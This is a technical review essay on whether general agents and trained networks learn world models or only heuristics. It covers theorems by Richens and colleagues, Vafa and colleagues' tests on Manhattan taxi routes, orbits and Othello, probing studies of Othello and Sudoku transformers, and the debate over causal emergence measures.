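*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. It responds to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of it.

The environment is a Markov process with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the current state and its actions affect the transition probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a1, waiting there, and landing on a2 at the next step. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal can also include several sequences, in which case the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance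 of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

We can put the four-state chain in this form by giving an agent two actions. The chain follows its original table if the agent waits, but moves to the other block with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1 if the agent pushes. An observer wants to know the probability that waiting in a1 leads to a2, which is 0.45.

The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways, both of which require it to return to a1 and wait there ten times. If the agent's very first action is to wait, it succeeds if the chain lands on a2 at most k times, and if its first action is to push, it succeeds if the chain lands on a2 more than k times. When k is 3, the probability of at most 3 landings is only 0.27, so an optimal agent pushes. When k is 4, the probability of at most 4 landings is 0.504, so the agent waits. The observer concludes that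 the probability of landing on a2 on each attempt is about 4/10, or 0.40. With 100 attempts, the agent switches from pushing to waiting at k = 45, which gives an estimate of 0.45.

Each attempt takes two subgoals and the first action takes one, so ten attempts require a depth of 21. For an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ of a transition probability p satisfies

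|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When p is 0.45, this gives:

| Maximum depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 0.157 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 201 | 0.5 | 0.070 |
| 2,001 | 0.9 | 0.050 |

Perhaps most surprisingly, the last row shows that even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model, provided it can do this for very deep goals. For a rare transition with p = 0.001, however, the bound at depth 201 with no failures is about 0.003, three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent at this depth and know almost nothing about how often such a transition occurs.

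The result does not hold for agents that optimise only the next step. If such an agent is in A and wants to be in B, it pushes. The observer can infer that pushing is at least as good as waiting, but this would be true whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.3 and 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for all next-step goals does not bound any single transition probability. Cheryl's assistant also makes only one decision, but there the observer could vary the environment and use the probability q for the same purpose as the count k here.

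Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. However, the experimenters had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract a model an agent already has, but not whether agents built without an explicit model acquire one.

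### Why new environments demand more than new goals

Together, the two papers imply that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, where one influences the other within the same time step. For example, suppose an agent controls a heater, and each state consists of a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading at that moment. The transition table gives the probability of each combination of temperature and reading after each action. With this table, the agent can plan for any goal about the two variables.

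But the table does not show whether the temperature causes the reading or the reading causes the temperature, and almost any such table is compatible with either. An agent that only pursues goals in this environment never needs to know which is right. If someone jams the thermometer at 15 degrees, however, the agent has to know the direction of causation to judge whether the room is still warm.

The transition table contains some causal information, since it gives the effects of the agent's own actions. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge a goal-pursuing agent needs. Their theorem therefore supports the claim that general agents have models that predict the results of their actions. Only the theorem about shifts supports the stronger claim that agents model the environment's full causal structure.

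### Which level an agent is forced to learn

Both theorems take the variables or states of the environment as given, so competent agents must model the four-state chain at whichever level we describe it, whether by its exact states or by its blocks. We can test whether competence at the macro-level requires an agent to learn the micro-level by comparing two environments that differ only at the micro-level.

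In a lopsided version of the original chain, each action (waiting or pushing) switches blocks with the same probability as before, but the chain lands on the first state of the block it reaches (a1 or b1) nine times out of ten. Waiting in a1 leads back to a1 with probability 0.81, compared with 0.45 in the original.

Suppose an agent pursues only goals about blocks, such as reaching B and then staying there for three steps. In the original chain, a policy that ignores everything except the blocks can be optimal for all such goals, at any depth. The same policy is optimal in the lopsided chain, because the blocks behave identically there, so no one could tell from the policy whether the probability is 0.45 or 0.81. To pursue these goals optimally, the agent must know how waiting and pushing affect the blocks, and must know this more precisely for deeper goals, but it never needs to know anything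 about the states within a block.

This result relies on the blocks being closed. In the variant chain from the previous section, waiting leaves the block with probability 0.02 from a1 or b1 and 0.18 from a2 or b2. Suppose pushing leaves it with probability 0.10 from every state, and the goal is to switch blocks on the next step. The best policy is to push from a1 and wait from a2, but an agent that tracks only the blocks has to treat both states alike. If it always pushes, its chance of success from a2 is 0.10 instead of the best possible 0.18, a failure rate of 44 per cent. If it always waits, its failure rate from a1 is 80 per cent. In the variant, an agent therefore needs micro-level knowledge to do well even on macro-level goals.

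When a level is nearly closed, an approximate macro-level model can be good enough for an agent with short-term goals but inadequate for one with long-term goals in the same environment. Suppose waiting leaves the block with probability 0.09 or 0.11, depending on the state. An agent that ignores this difference and always pushes has a failure rate of at most 9 per cent on a single switch. But if the goal is to switch blocks ten times in a row, starting from a2, the small disadvantages multiply and its failure rate is 41 per cent.

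Shifts can force an agent to learn the micro-level even if its reward depends only on an exactly closed macro-level. Suppose an agent knows that the original chain is in block A and bets on which block the chain will be in after the next step. Without a shift, the agent should bet on A. Now suppose that, after the step, an operator moves the chain to b1 unless it has landed on a1. This shift is a local intervention, so Richens and Everitt's theorem requires the agent to handle it. The chain is then in A with probability 0.45, so the agent should bet on B. In the lopsided chain, the probability would be 0.81, so the agent should bet on A. An agent that knew only how the blocks behave could not choose between these bets.

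If every shift can be described in terms of blocks, such as moving the chain to A or swapping A and B, the same bets are best for both chains. The agent then needs to know only the causal relations between blocks.

So the theorems are compatible with the view that agents learn macro-level models, and for some agents they support it. An agent whose goals and shifts involve only a closed macro-level must have a causal model of that level, but it need not have a finer one. The theorems depart from this view for an agent that must cope with micro-level shifts, since that agent would need a finer model. For the gas with 40 molecules, the full theorem would require an agent to respond well to every intervention on every molecule, and it is hard to think of an animal or a machine that has to do this.

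### Objections and extensions

One objection is that the theorems concern what an observer can extract from an agent's behaviour, which may differ from anything the agent represents. A lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem, and an observer could calculate all the transition probabilities from it, but no part of it would resemble a model that the agent consults. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model but does not show that the agent uses one, for example to plan. Such a table would be far too large for any real agent, so limits on memory may favour something more like a model, but that argument is separate from the theorems.

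They also address the worry that the procedure recovers the real environment rather than the agent's view of it. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own, possibly mistaken, model, the same procedure recovers that model. This version assumes that the agent has a model, whereas the original theorem assumes only that the agent is competent.

Another objection is that agents rarely receive a description of how their environment has changed. If Cheryl's assistant sees a banana and can't tell whether a coin toss put it there, it will do badly on either ordinary days or coin-toss days. Richens and Everitt reply that it is easier to adapt to a known shift than to an unknown one, so an agent facing unknown shifts also needs any knowledge it would need for known ones. That is correct, but this also means few agents will satisfy the theorem's conditions, since an agent's inputs often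 do not reveal the shift. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the planner receives no description of the shift and instead maintains a joint belief about the current state and which shift has occurred.

The procedure for shifts also demands a lot of the observer, because it works only for variables that the observer can name and intervene on. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that finding out what an AI system knows is difficult exactly when the relevant variable is hidden from its developers.

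Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. The 2025 theorem covers only agents that see the full state and never randomise. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that see only part of the state and may choose actions at random. He concludes that agents cannot avoid learning their environment by randomising, and that even agents less general than the original theorem required must contain a model. The most restrictive assumption of the theorem about shifts is that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which rules out most control tasks. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this assumption, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts* cites a paper that, judging by its title, does so, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

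The largest gap between the theorems and real agents is the breadth of competence the theorems assume. The proof of the 2025 theorem requires much less competence than the theorem's statement assumes, since it uses only about as many goals for each transition probability as there are attempts. But the theorem about shifts requires low regret under local interventions on all the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer shifts to have learned correspondingly less of the causal structure, but they do not prove how much.

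## The case that learners acquire heuristics and not a causal model

Most trained networks only have to predict the next item in sequences that resemble their training data, which is a much narrower task than the agents in those theorems have. A network could make these predictions with a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb.

In two papers, Keyon Vafa and his collaborators argue that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a network has learned a world model. They argue that many of the networks they tested behave as if they had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks, and that these heuristics fail when the task changes. They do not claim that networks can never learn world models.

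### Testing whether a network tracks the state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, study environments that work as deterministic finite automata. These have finitely many states. Only certain tokens are legal in each state, and the state and the token together determine the next state. Earlier researchers had tested networks by checking whether the token a network rates most likely is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that this test proves little, using a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping any record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

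The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, suggests a better test. It implies that for any two states in the smallest automaton that describes an environment, at least one continuation is legal from one state and not from the other. That continuation may be long, since two Connect Four boards can permit the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up on one of them. The states of the smallest automaton are similar to causal states, since both group histories that have the same future. The automaton records only which futures are possible, whereas causal states also record their probabilities.

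Vafa and colleagues use the theorem to build two tests. A network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives each of the continuation's tokens a probability above 1 per cent.

- The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state. The network passes if it accepts the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the real differences between their legal continuations that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences the network makes that are real.

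### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers that give directions on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on a map with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and another from random walks. The first network found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

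| Training routes | Legal next turns | Current intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict because it samples 30 continuations and counts one rejected turn in any of them as a failure. If the continuations averaged 25 turns and errors were independent, a network that wrongly rejected one turn in 330 would score only 0.10. So a low score might mean a network has the right map but makes occasional errors.

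Vafa and colleagues checked this by reconstructing a map from 6,400 routes that the random-walk network produced, adding a false street only when a route required one. This map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They then inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are not just random.

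They also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

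The shortest-path sequences average about 40 tokens, so at a 1 per cent detour rate only about a third of routes would include a detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

A detour is an intervention on the route. Shortest paths contain almost no information about what happens after an inefficient turn, just as Cheryl's diary contains none about bananas that someone else makes her eat. Random walks include turns of every kind. The random-walk network also had about 30 times as many training sequences as the shortest-path network and many more parameters. The network trained on altered shortest paths was equally large, so size alone cannot explain the random-walk network's advantage, but the amount of data may have contributed.

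These results are consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, since a few detours were enough to defeat the two networks with the lowest scores.

### A law of gravity that changes with the sample

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a trained network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some rules over others when a few new examples are compatible with many. They create many small data sets in which the output depends only on the true state of the environment, train a separate copy of the network on each, and compare the copies' predictions for new inputs. If the network's learning builds on the true state, inputs from similar states should receive similar predictions.

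Their main example is a transformer with 109 million parameters that learned to predict planets' positions from 10 million simulated sequences. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999). But its inductive bias had little to do with the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After further training on small data sets, the network often made different predictions for orbits in similar states and similar predictions for orbits in different states.

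Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. When they gave the true state to a simple method that copies the answers from the two most similar examples, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

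The training data included two true forces from each test orbit. The masses stay constant along an orbit, so these two values are enough in principle to determine everything about the force except how it varies with distance. This answers the possible objection that a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so no network could work out the force from positions alone. The network also failed in a version with two bodies of similar mass.

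Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and made each bin a separate token. The network starts with an unrelated random code for every bin, so it has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only partly. The best linear readout of a bin's position from its code had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. A network that represents distances this badly is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance. In smaller experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found a scaling rule which implies that a network with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to learn the bins' positions equally well.

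Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. They found that with a long history of positions as input, the transformer fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler did. When they limited the input to the most recent positions, it came to represent forces, as Isaac Newton did.

The ellipse is a good compact description of an undisturbed orbit. Its shape stays the same, so the shape and the planet's current place on it are enough to predict where the planet will go. But if the sun's mass suddenly halved, the old ellipse would give the wrong answer, while the force law would still apply. In this case, a shorter memory favoured the causal model.

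### Laws in generated video

Video is a harder case because a network that predicts pixels receives no coordinates. According to the survey *World Models*, current video generators capture regularities, such as the tendency of objects to fall, but can produce physically implausible scenes in situations that are rare in their training data.

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured which parts of a physical law video generators reproduce. The videos show a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each frame has 35,840 pixels, but given the ceiling's motion and the lamp's fixed dimensions, the swing depends on only two changing quantities: the lamp's angle and how fast that angle is changing.

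None of six existing video generators produced a normal swing of a hanging lamp in any of 60 test cases. After training on 5,206 simulated videos, using the standard objective with no term for physics, all six reproduced resonance, the large swings that occur when the ceiling shakes near the lamp's natural frequency. Five also reproduced a much subtler effect, which is that a pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one (7.1 per cent longer at 60 degrees than at 10 degrees). The terms responsible for this effect accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos.

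The generators also responded to interventions. When Li, Wang and colleagues halved, switched or stopped the shaking partway through, five of the six generators produced the correct change in motion in at least 53 of 63 cases, and the sixth did so in 27.

However, most of the generators could not apply what they had learned to a single picture. The experimenters gave them one frame of a lamp at 60 degrees, about to swing from rest. Only one generator, Wan, produced the correct motion, and only in three of four runs. Another, Hunyuan, left the lamp motionless. When given a two-second video of real swinging that ended in the same pose, Hunyuan continued the motion correctly, including the longer period. So Hunyuan could follow the law once the video supplied the lamp's state, but failed to infer that state from a single frame.

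These results look more favourable than those for planets, partly because the standard is different. Li, Wang and colleagues count a law as learned if the videos obey it in new cases, whatever happens inside the network. By that standard, the orbit network had also learned gravity, at least for undisturbed orbits. But the lamp experiment includes interventions, so it is better evidence of a causal model than accurate orbits. The result is still narrow, because each generator needed thousands of videos of one kind of system.

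### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues' most direct evidence about macro-level models comes from two simpler environments. In one, a walker on a line of five positions can step left, step right or stay, but cannot step off either end. The other is Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on an eight-by-eight board. The experimenters gave each state a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks on 100 labelled examples, and observed how they labelled new sequences. In the scores below, 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the sequence from one token to the next.

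| Network | Line: treats the same state alike | Line: separates different states | Othello: treats the same state alike | Othello: separates different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All these networks chose legal moves almost every time, so they must have used some information about the state. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped together states with the same legal next moves, and the results support this. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at separating different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 at separating boards with different legal moves. In both environments, all five types of network were worse at separating states with the same legal moves. Networks trained to draw the board often drew a wrong board that had the right legal moves.

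Such a grouping is a coarse-graining, but it need not be a closed macro-level or a causal model. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all permit the same three moves, so the grouping has three blocks: the left end, the middle and the right end. If the walker chooses among its legal moves at random, its chance of reaching the left end on the next step is one third from position 2 and zero from positions 3 and 4, so the grouping is not lumpable. It also doesn't determine the effect of an intervention, because "step left from the middle" leads to the left end from position 2 and to another middle position from 3 or 4. Fixing this requires separating positions 2, 3 and 4, which restores the full description.

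Grouping positions by their legal moves gives a network enough information to produce its next output, but not always enough to update the grouping afterwards. A transformer can work around this because it can reread the whole sequence at every step. A recurrent network has only its running summary, so tracking the exact position is more useful to it. This may explain why all the other types of network, which carry such a summary, did better than the transformer on the line, although they had no consistent advantage in Othello.

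The grouping is only a tendency, and pretraining gave the networks useful information about the board. After further training, the pretrained Othello transformer judged which colour had more pieces with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained from scratch.

### Structured models of games and puzzles

Othello was already the best-known example for the opposing view. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to continue lists of moves with no prior knowledge of the rules. Non-linear probes could read the board from its activations, and changing the board represented there could change its moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if it distinguished "mine" from "theirs" rather than black from white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023)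 likewise reports a linear representation of the opponent's pieces that affects the network's decisions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, which learned similar board features.

A 2024 reanalysis, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, concluded that the network's internal calculations were a collection of local rules. This is compatible with the probing results, because many local rules could together produce a board that a probe can read.

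The training data also matter. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that an Othello network trained on tournament games had a compression score of 0.00, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. With random detours on 10 per cent of moves, the tournament network completed 5 per cent of its games legally and the synthetic one completed 97 per cent. The synthetic network's results show that a model can clearly pass these tests.

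Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found a representation that comes closer to a macro-level one. They trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of a Sudoku solver, and it solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles. In Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Linear probes on the middle layers perfectly predicted whether a given digit was already in a given row, column or box, but probes for which digit filled a particular cell never got above about 80 per cent.

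Probes also identified perfectly which digits could still go in a particular cell, so the network has information about individual cells. But for the same digit, probes for two cells in the same row pointed in partly similar directions, probes for cells that shared both a row and a box were more similar, and probes for unrelated cells were nearly independent. Kniazev and Fijalkow infer that the network builds its information about cells from information about rows, columns and boxes.

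To test whether the network uses this information, they changed its activations to indicate that a digit was already in the relevant row, column and box. The network's top choice changed in about 99 per cent of cases, but the rate was already at least 95 per cent in the earliest layers, before the stable representation appears. The drop in the original choice's score is more informative. It peaked at about 25 points in the middle of the network, compared with 9 to 15 points in the earliest layers, and the new choice at that point was still legal about three-quarters of the time.

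The table of which digits each row, column and box contains is a coarse-graining, because different grids can produce the same table. For example, the table is the same whether the 5s are in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4, or in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1. It is also closed under the solver's placements. Writing a digit in a cell only marks that digit as present in one row, one column and one box, so the old table and the placement determine the new table. The table alone does not quite determine which placements are legal, because it does not record which cells are empty.

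The Sudoku network therefore has much of what the macro-level view predicts. But the network needs the same table to choose its next placement. Unlike on the five-position line, the distinctions that matter for the next output in Sudoku are nearly enough to determine their own next values. The experiment therefore does not show whether the network tends to learn closed levels or just learns whatever its next output requires. It also covers only one network and one kind of puzzle.

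In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small transformers on chess games, then played legal moves against them chosen to provoke illegal replies. Every network made some illegal moves. The most effective attack succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of games against networks trained on random games. An attack that tried to disrupt the board state a probe decoded from the network was usually less effective than playing random moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the networks the decoded board state plays no causal role in predicting the next move.

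### Could the failures come from coarse but sound models?

A defender of the macro-level view might say these tests are unfair because they score networks against the full state. A network with a sound macro-level model would merge some states and therefore score lower.

This reply works only for some kinds of failure. Suppose a network on the five-position line tracked only the walker's distance from the nearest end, which under random moves is a closed macro-level with three values. The network would fail to distinguish position 1 from 5, or 2 from 4. But it would always treat two sequences that lead to the same position alike, because they also lead to the same distance. In general, the only mistake a coarse model makes in grouping histories is to merge too many of them.

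Coarseness therefore cannot explain why the taxi networks predicted different continuations after two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. It also cannot explain why the transformer scored only 0.48 at treating identical positions on the line alike, or why the tournament Othello network failed the compression test completely.

A sound macro-level model can group different states together, which could explain some of the failures to separate them. The Othello transformer is the best candidate. After pretraining, its score for treating the same board alike was 0.70, almost the same as an untrained copy's, but its score for separating different boards was 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the untrained copy. We would expect this if pretraining had taught it to merge boards. But it seems to merge boards that have the same legal moves, and two such boards can have different legal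 moves after the same next move, so there is little reason to call its grouping sound.

The reply is also weak when the task requires detail that a macro-level model leaves out. A model of Manhattan's neighbourhoods might predict which neighbourhood a taxi will reach next, but it could not show whether a left turn is legal at a particular corner. The taxi networks had to give exact directions, and after detours many of those directions were impossible.

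The true state in the planet test is already a macro-level description. It describes a planet by its mass, position and velocity instead of its atoms, and these variables follow their own simple law. The orbit network failed to use them, which is evidence against the claim that training reliably finds the macro level, although Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a different design can find it.

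The inductive-bias probe could test the reply directly, because the experimenter chooses which world model to compare with the network. In an environment with a known closed level, such as the gas in two chambers, the experimenter could score the network against the full state, the closed level and a grouping by possible next outputs. A network with a sound macro-level model should match the closed level best.

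## The case that macro-level causation depends on the measure chosen

A researcher who wants to test whether a network has learned the right macro-level must first say which level that is. An environment can have many closed levels, so closure alone does not settle this. In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a way to measure the causal power of each level, and claimed that a macro-level can have more causal power than the micro-level beneath it. If they are right, the environment itself determines which level an agent should learn. Their critics reply that the macro-level's advantage comes from the way the measure weights the two levels. Other researchers have since proposed measures that give conflicting results for the same systems.

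### Effective information

The 2013 theory uses effective information, which measures how much the state a system is put into affects its next state. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the mutual information between the chosen state and the next one. It equals the entropy of the average row of the system's transition table minus the average entropy of the rows.

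Suppose a system has four states, c1 to c4. From c1, c2 or c3 it moves to one of those three with equal probability, and if it is in c4, it stays there. The average of the four rows of the transition matrix gives each state a probability of 1/4, so its entropy is 2 bits. The rows for c1, c2 and c3 each have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and the row for c4 has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is 1.189 bits. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits.

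We can group c1, c2 and c3 into a block C and let c4 form a block D on its own. Each block always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets the two blocks equally often, the effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than at the micro-level, and Hoel and his colleagues call this increase causal emergence.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains how this can happen by splitting the measure into parts. For a system with n states,

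effective information = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor and 0 if successors are completely random. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor and 0 if, on average, they lead to all states equally. In the example, degeneracy is 0 at both levels. Grouping the states halves log₂ n from 2 to 1 but raises determinism from 0.41 to 1, so the product of the two increases. The gain from grouping grows with the number of wandering states. With one fixed state, the micro-level scores about 0.54 bits if there are seven wandering states and about 0.01 if there are 999, while the two blocks always score 1.

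The macro-level can score higher than the micro-level even without randomness. Hoel also describes a network of six logic gates in which each state fully determines the next, but many states lead to the same one. The network scores 2.43 bits at the micro-level and 3 bits at the best macro-level.

Effective information and closure are different properties. The original four-state chain, with blocks A and B, has 0.53 bits of effective information at both levels, so its blocks are closed without being causally emergent. In the gas with 40 molecules, the number of molecules in the first chamber is also exactly closed, but its effective information is 4.0 bits, far below the 36.3 bits of the full description.

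A level can also be emergent without being closed. Suppose c3 now leads to c4 one time in ten, and otherwise to c1, c2 or c3 at random. Effective information is still higher for the blocks C and D (0.89 bits) than for the four states (0.73 bits). But the effect of putting the system in C depends on the exact state, as it did with the blocks of the variant chain. The chance of reaching D on the next step is 0.10 from c3 and zero from c1 or c2. The measure hides this difference by averaging over the three states, which gives 0.033, the wrong probability for all of them.

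### Equal weights at two levels

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the macro-level's advantage a normalisation issue. Setting c1, c2, c3 and c4 equally often puts the system in C three-quarters of the time, whereas setting C and D equally often puts it in C half the time. These are different experiments, and comparing effective information across the two levels means comparing the micro-level result of one with the macro-level result of the other.

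| How the experimenter sets the system | Weights on c1, c2, c3, c4 | Information at the micro-level | Information at the macro-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state equally often | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | **0.81 bits** | 0.81 bits |
| Each block equally often | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | **1 bit** |

The theory compares the figures in bold. Within either row, the macro-level's advantage vanishes. Anyone who knows the exact state can work out the block, so whenever the weights match, the micro-level carries at least as much information about what happens next as the macro-level does. Aaronson accepts higher-level explanations, such as that he scratched his nose because it itched, but denies that they pose any difficulty for reductionism.

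Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence*, on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective, that matching the weights would make macro-level causes depend on irrelevant details. For example, a light switch that controls a bulb perfectly might have twice as many arrangements of atoms for "up" as for "down". An experimenter who had to weight all the arrangements equally would put the switch up two-thirds of the time instead of half. The information it carries about the bulb would fall from 1 bit to 0.92, although the wiring had not changed. In practice, experimenters don't weight states this way. A medical trial can assign equal numbers of patients to two treatments without anyone counting the molecular states that correspond to each. Hoel also objects to the reverse choice, giving the micro-level the macro-level's weights, because it builds the macro-level grouping into what should be a micro-level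 experiment.

These are good reasons to set blocks equally often when studying blocks. They do not show that the macro-level has causal power that the micro-level lacks, since anyone could carry out the experiment in the table's second row and record it at the micro-level. Hoel accepts that the micro-level determines everything about the macro-level. He and Aaronson agree on every number in the table but disagree about whether comparing the bold figures is meaningful.

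Hoel had offered a deeper justification, based on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A noisy channel's capacity is the most information it can carry per use when the sender chooses the best mix of inputs. A good code can approach this limit by using inputs that the noise won't confuse. Hoel treats a system's transition table as a channel, with interventions as inputs and their effects as outputs, and a macro-level model as a code. In the example, c1, c2 and c3 have identical effects, so a sender does best by signaling "C" and "D" equally often, which gives a capacity of 1 bit. Setting the two blocks equally often reaches this capacity, while setting the four states equally often falls short of it.

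The analogy explains where the extra information comes from, but it also supports Aaronson's point. The capacity belongs to the micro-level table, and no grouping can exceed it. The grouping supplies a better choice of interventions. That choice may help someone deciding what to do, but a system need not receive interventions in the mix that uses its capacity best.

The result also depends on the length of a time step. Consider four states in which d1 leads to d2, d2 leads to d3, and d3 and d4 each lead to themselves. Over one step, the states score 1.5 bits, and a grouping of d1, d2 and d3 against d4 scores 1 bit. Over two steps, d1, d2 and d3 all end in d3, so the states score 0.81 bits while the grouping still scores 1 bit. An observer who checks the system every two steps would therefore find causal emergence, while one who checks it every step would not.

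Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that the theory of causal emergence supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, in which a coarse description gives people more explanatory or predictive power. Any intervention that sets a macro-level variable also sets the micro-level, so there is no separate macro-level process that could have the extra causal power. He compares macro-levels to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls real patterns, regularities that allow a more efficient description than a list of every detail. Whether a description is more efficient is an objective matter, even though people benefit only by using it, so he does not conclude that macro-levels are arbitrary. This weaker kind of emergence may be all a theory of learning needs, since a learner is looking for a useful description.

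Hoel concedes in his blog post that nobody has proved that effective information is the only correct measure of causation. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), he and Renzo Comolatti tried to make the theory less dependent on that measure. They applied more than a dozen measures from different fields to a model system, and every one showed causal emergence when transitions were uncertain enough. Effective information was the most conservative of them. They also report that emergence is relatively insensitive to how the experimenter weights the interventions.

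This makes it unlikely that causal emergence is a quirk of one formula. But the measures are not fully independent, because they all combine how reliably a cause produces its effect with how rarely the effect occurs without that cause. Mutual information with weights matched across levels is also a reasonable measure, and under it the macro-level can never score higher than the micro-level.

### The revised theory

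In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaces effective information as the test of emergence with a score equal to determinism minus degeneracy. The score omits the factor of log₂ n, so it runs from 0 to 1 and gives the fraction of the largest possible effective information that a level achieves. For the system with states c1 to c4, it rises from 0.41 at the micro-level to 1 for the blocks. Hoel also gives a version based directly on the two components.

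The change answers part of Aaronson's objection. With the matched weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the micro-level scores 0.5 and the macro-level still scores 1, so the macro-level's advantage no longer depends on weighting the two levels differently. Hoel still recommends equal weights at each level, but the theory does not require them.

He now also discards any macro level that misrepresents the dynamics. To check a grouping, he starts the system in every possible state and compares the micro and macro predictions over the next five steps. This check rules out blocks C and D in the version where c3 sometimes leads to c4.

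| System | Grouping | Closed? | Effective information, micro → macro (bits) | New score, micro → macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 to c4 | C, D | Yes | 0.81 → 1 | 0.41 → 1 |
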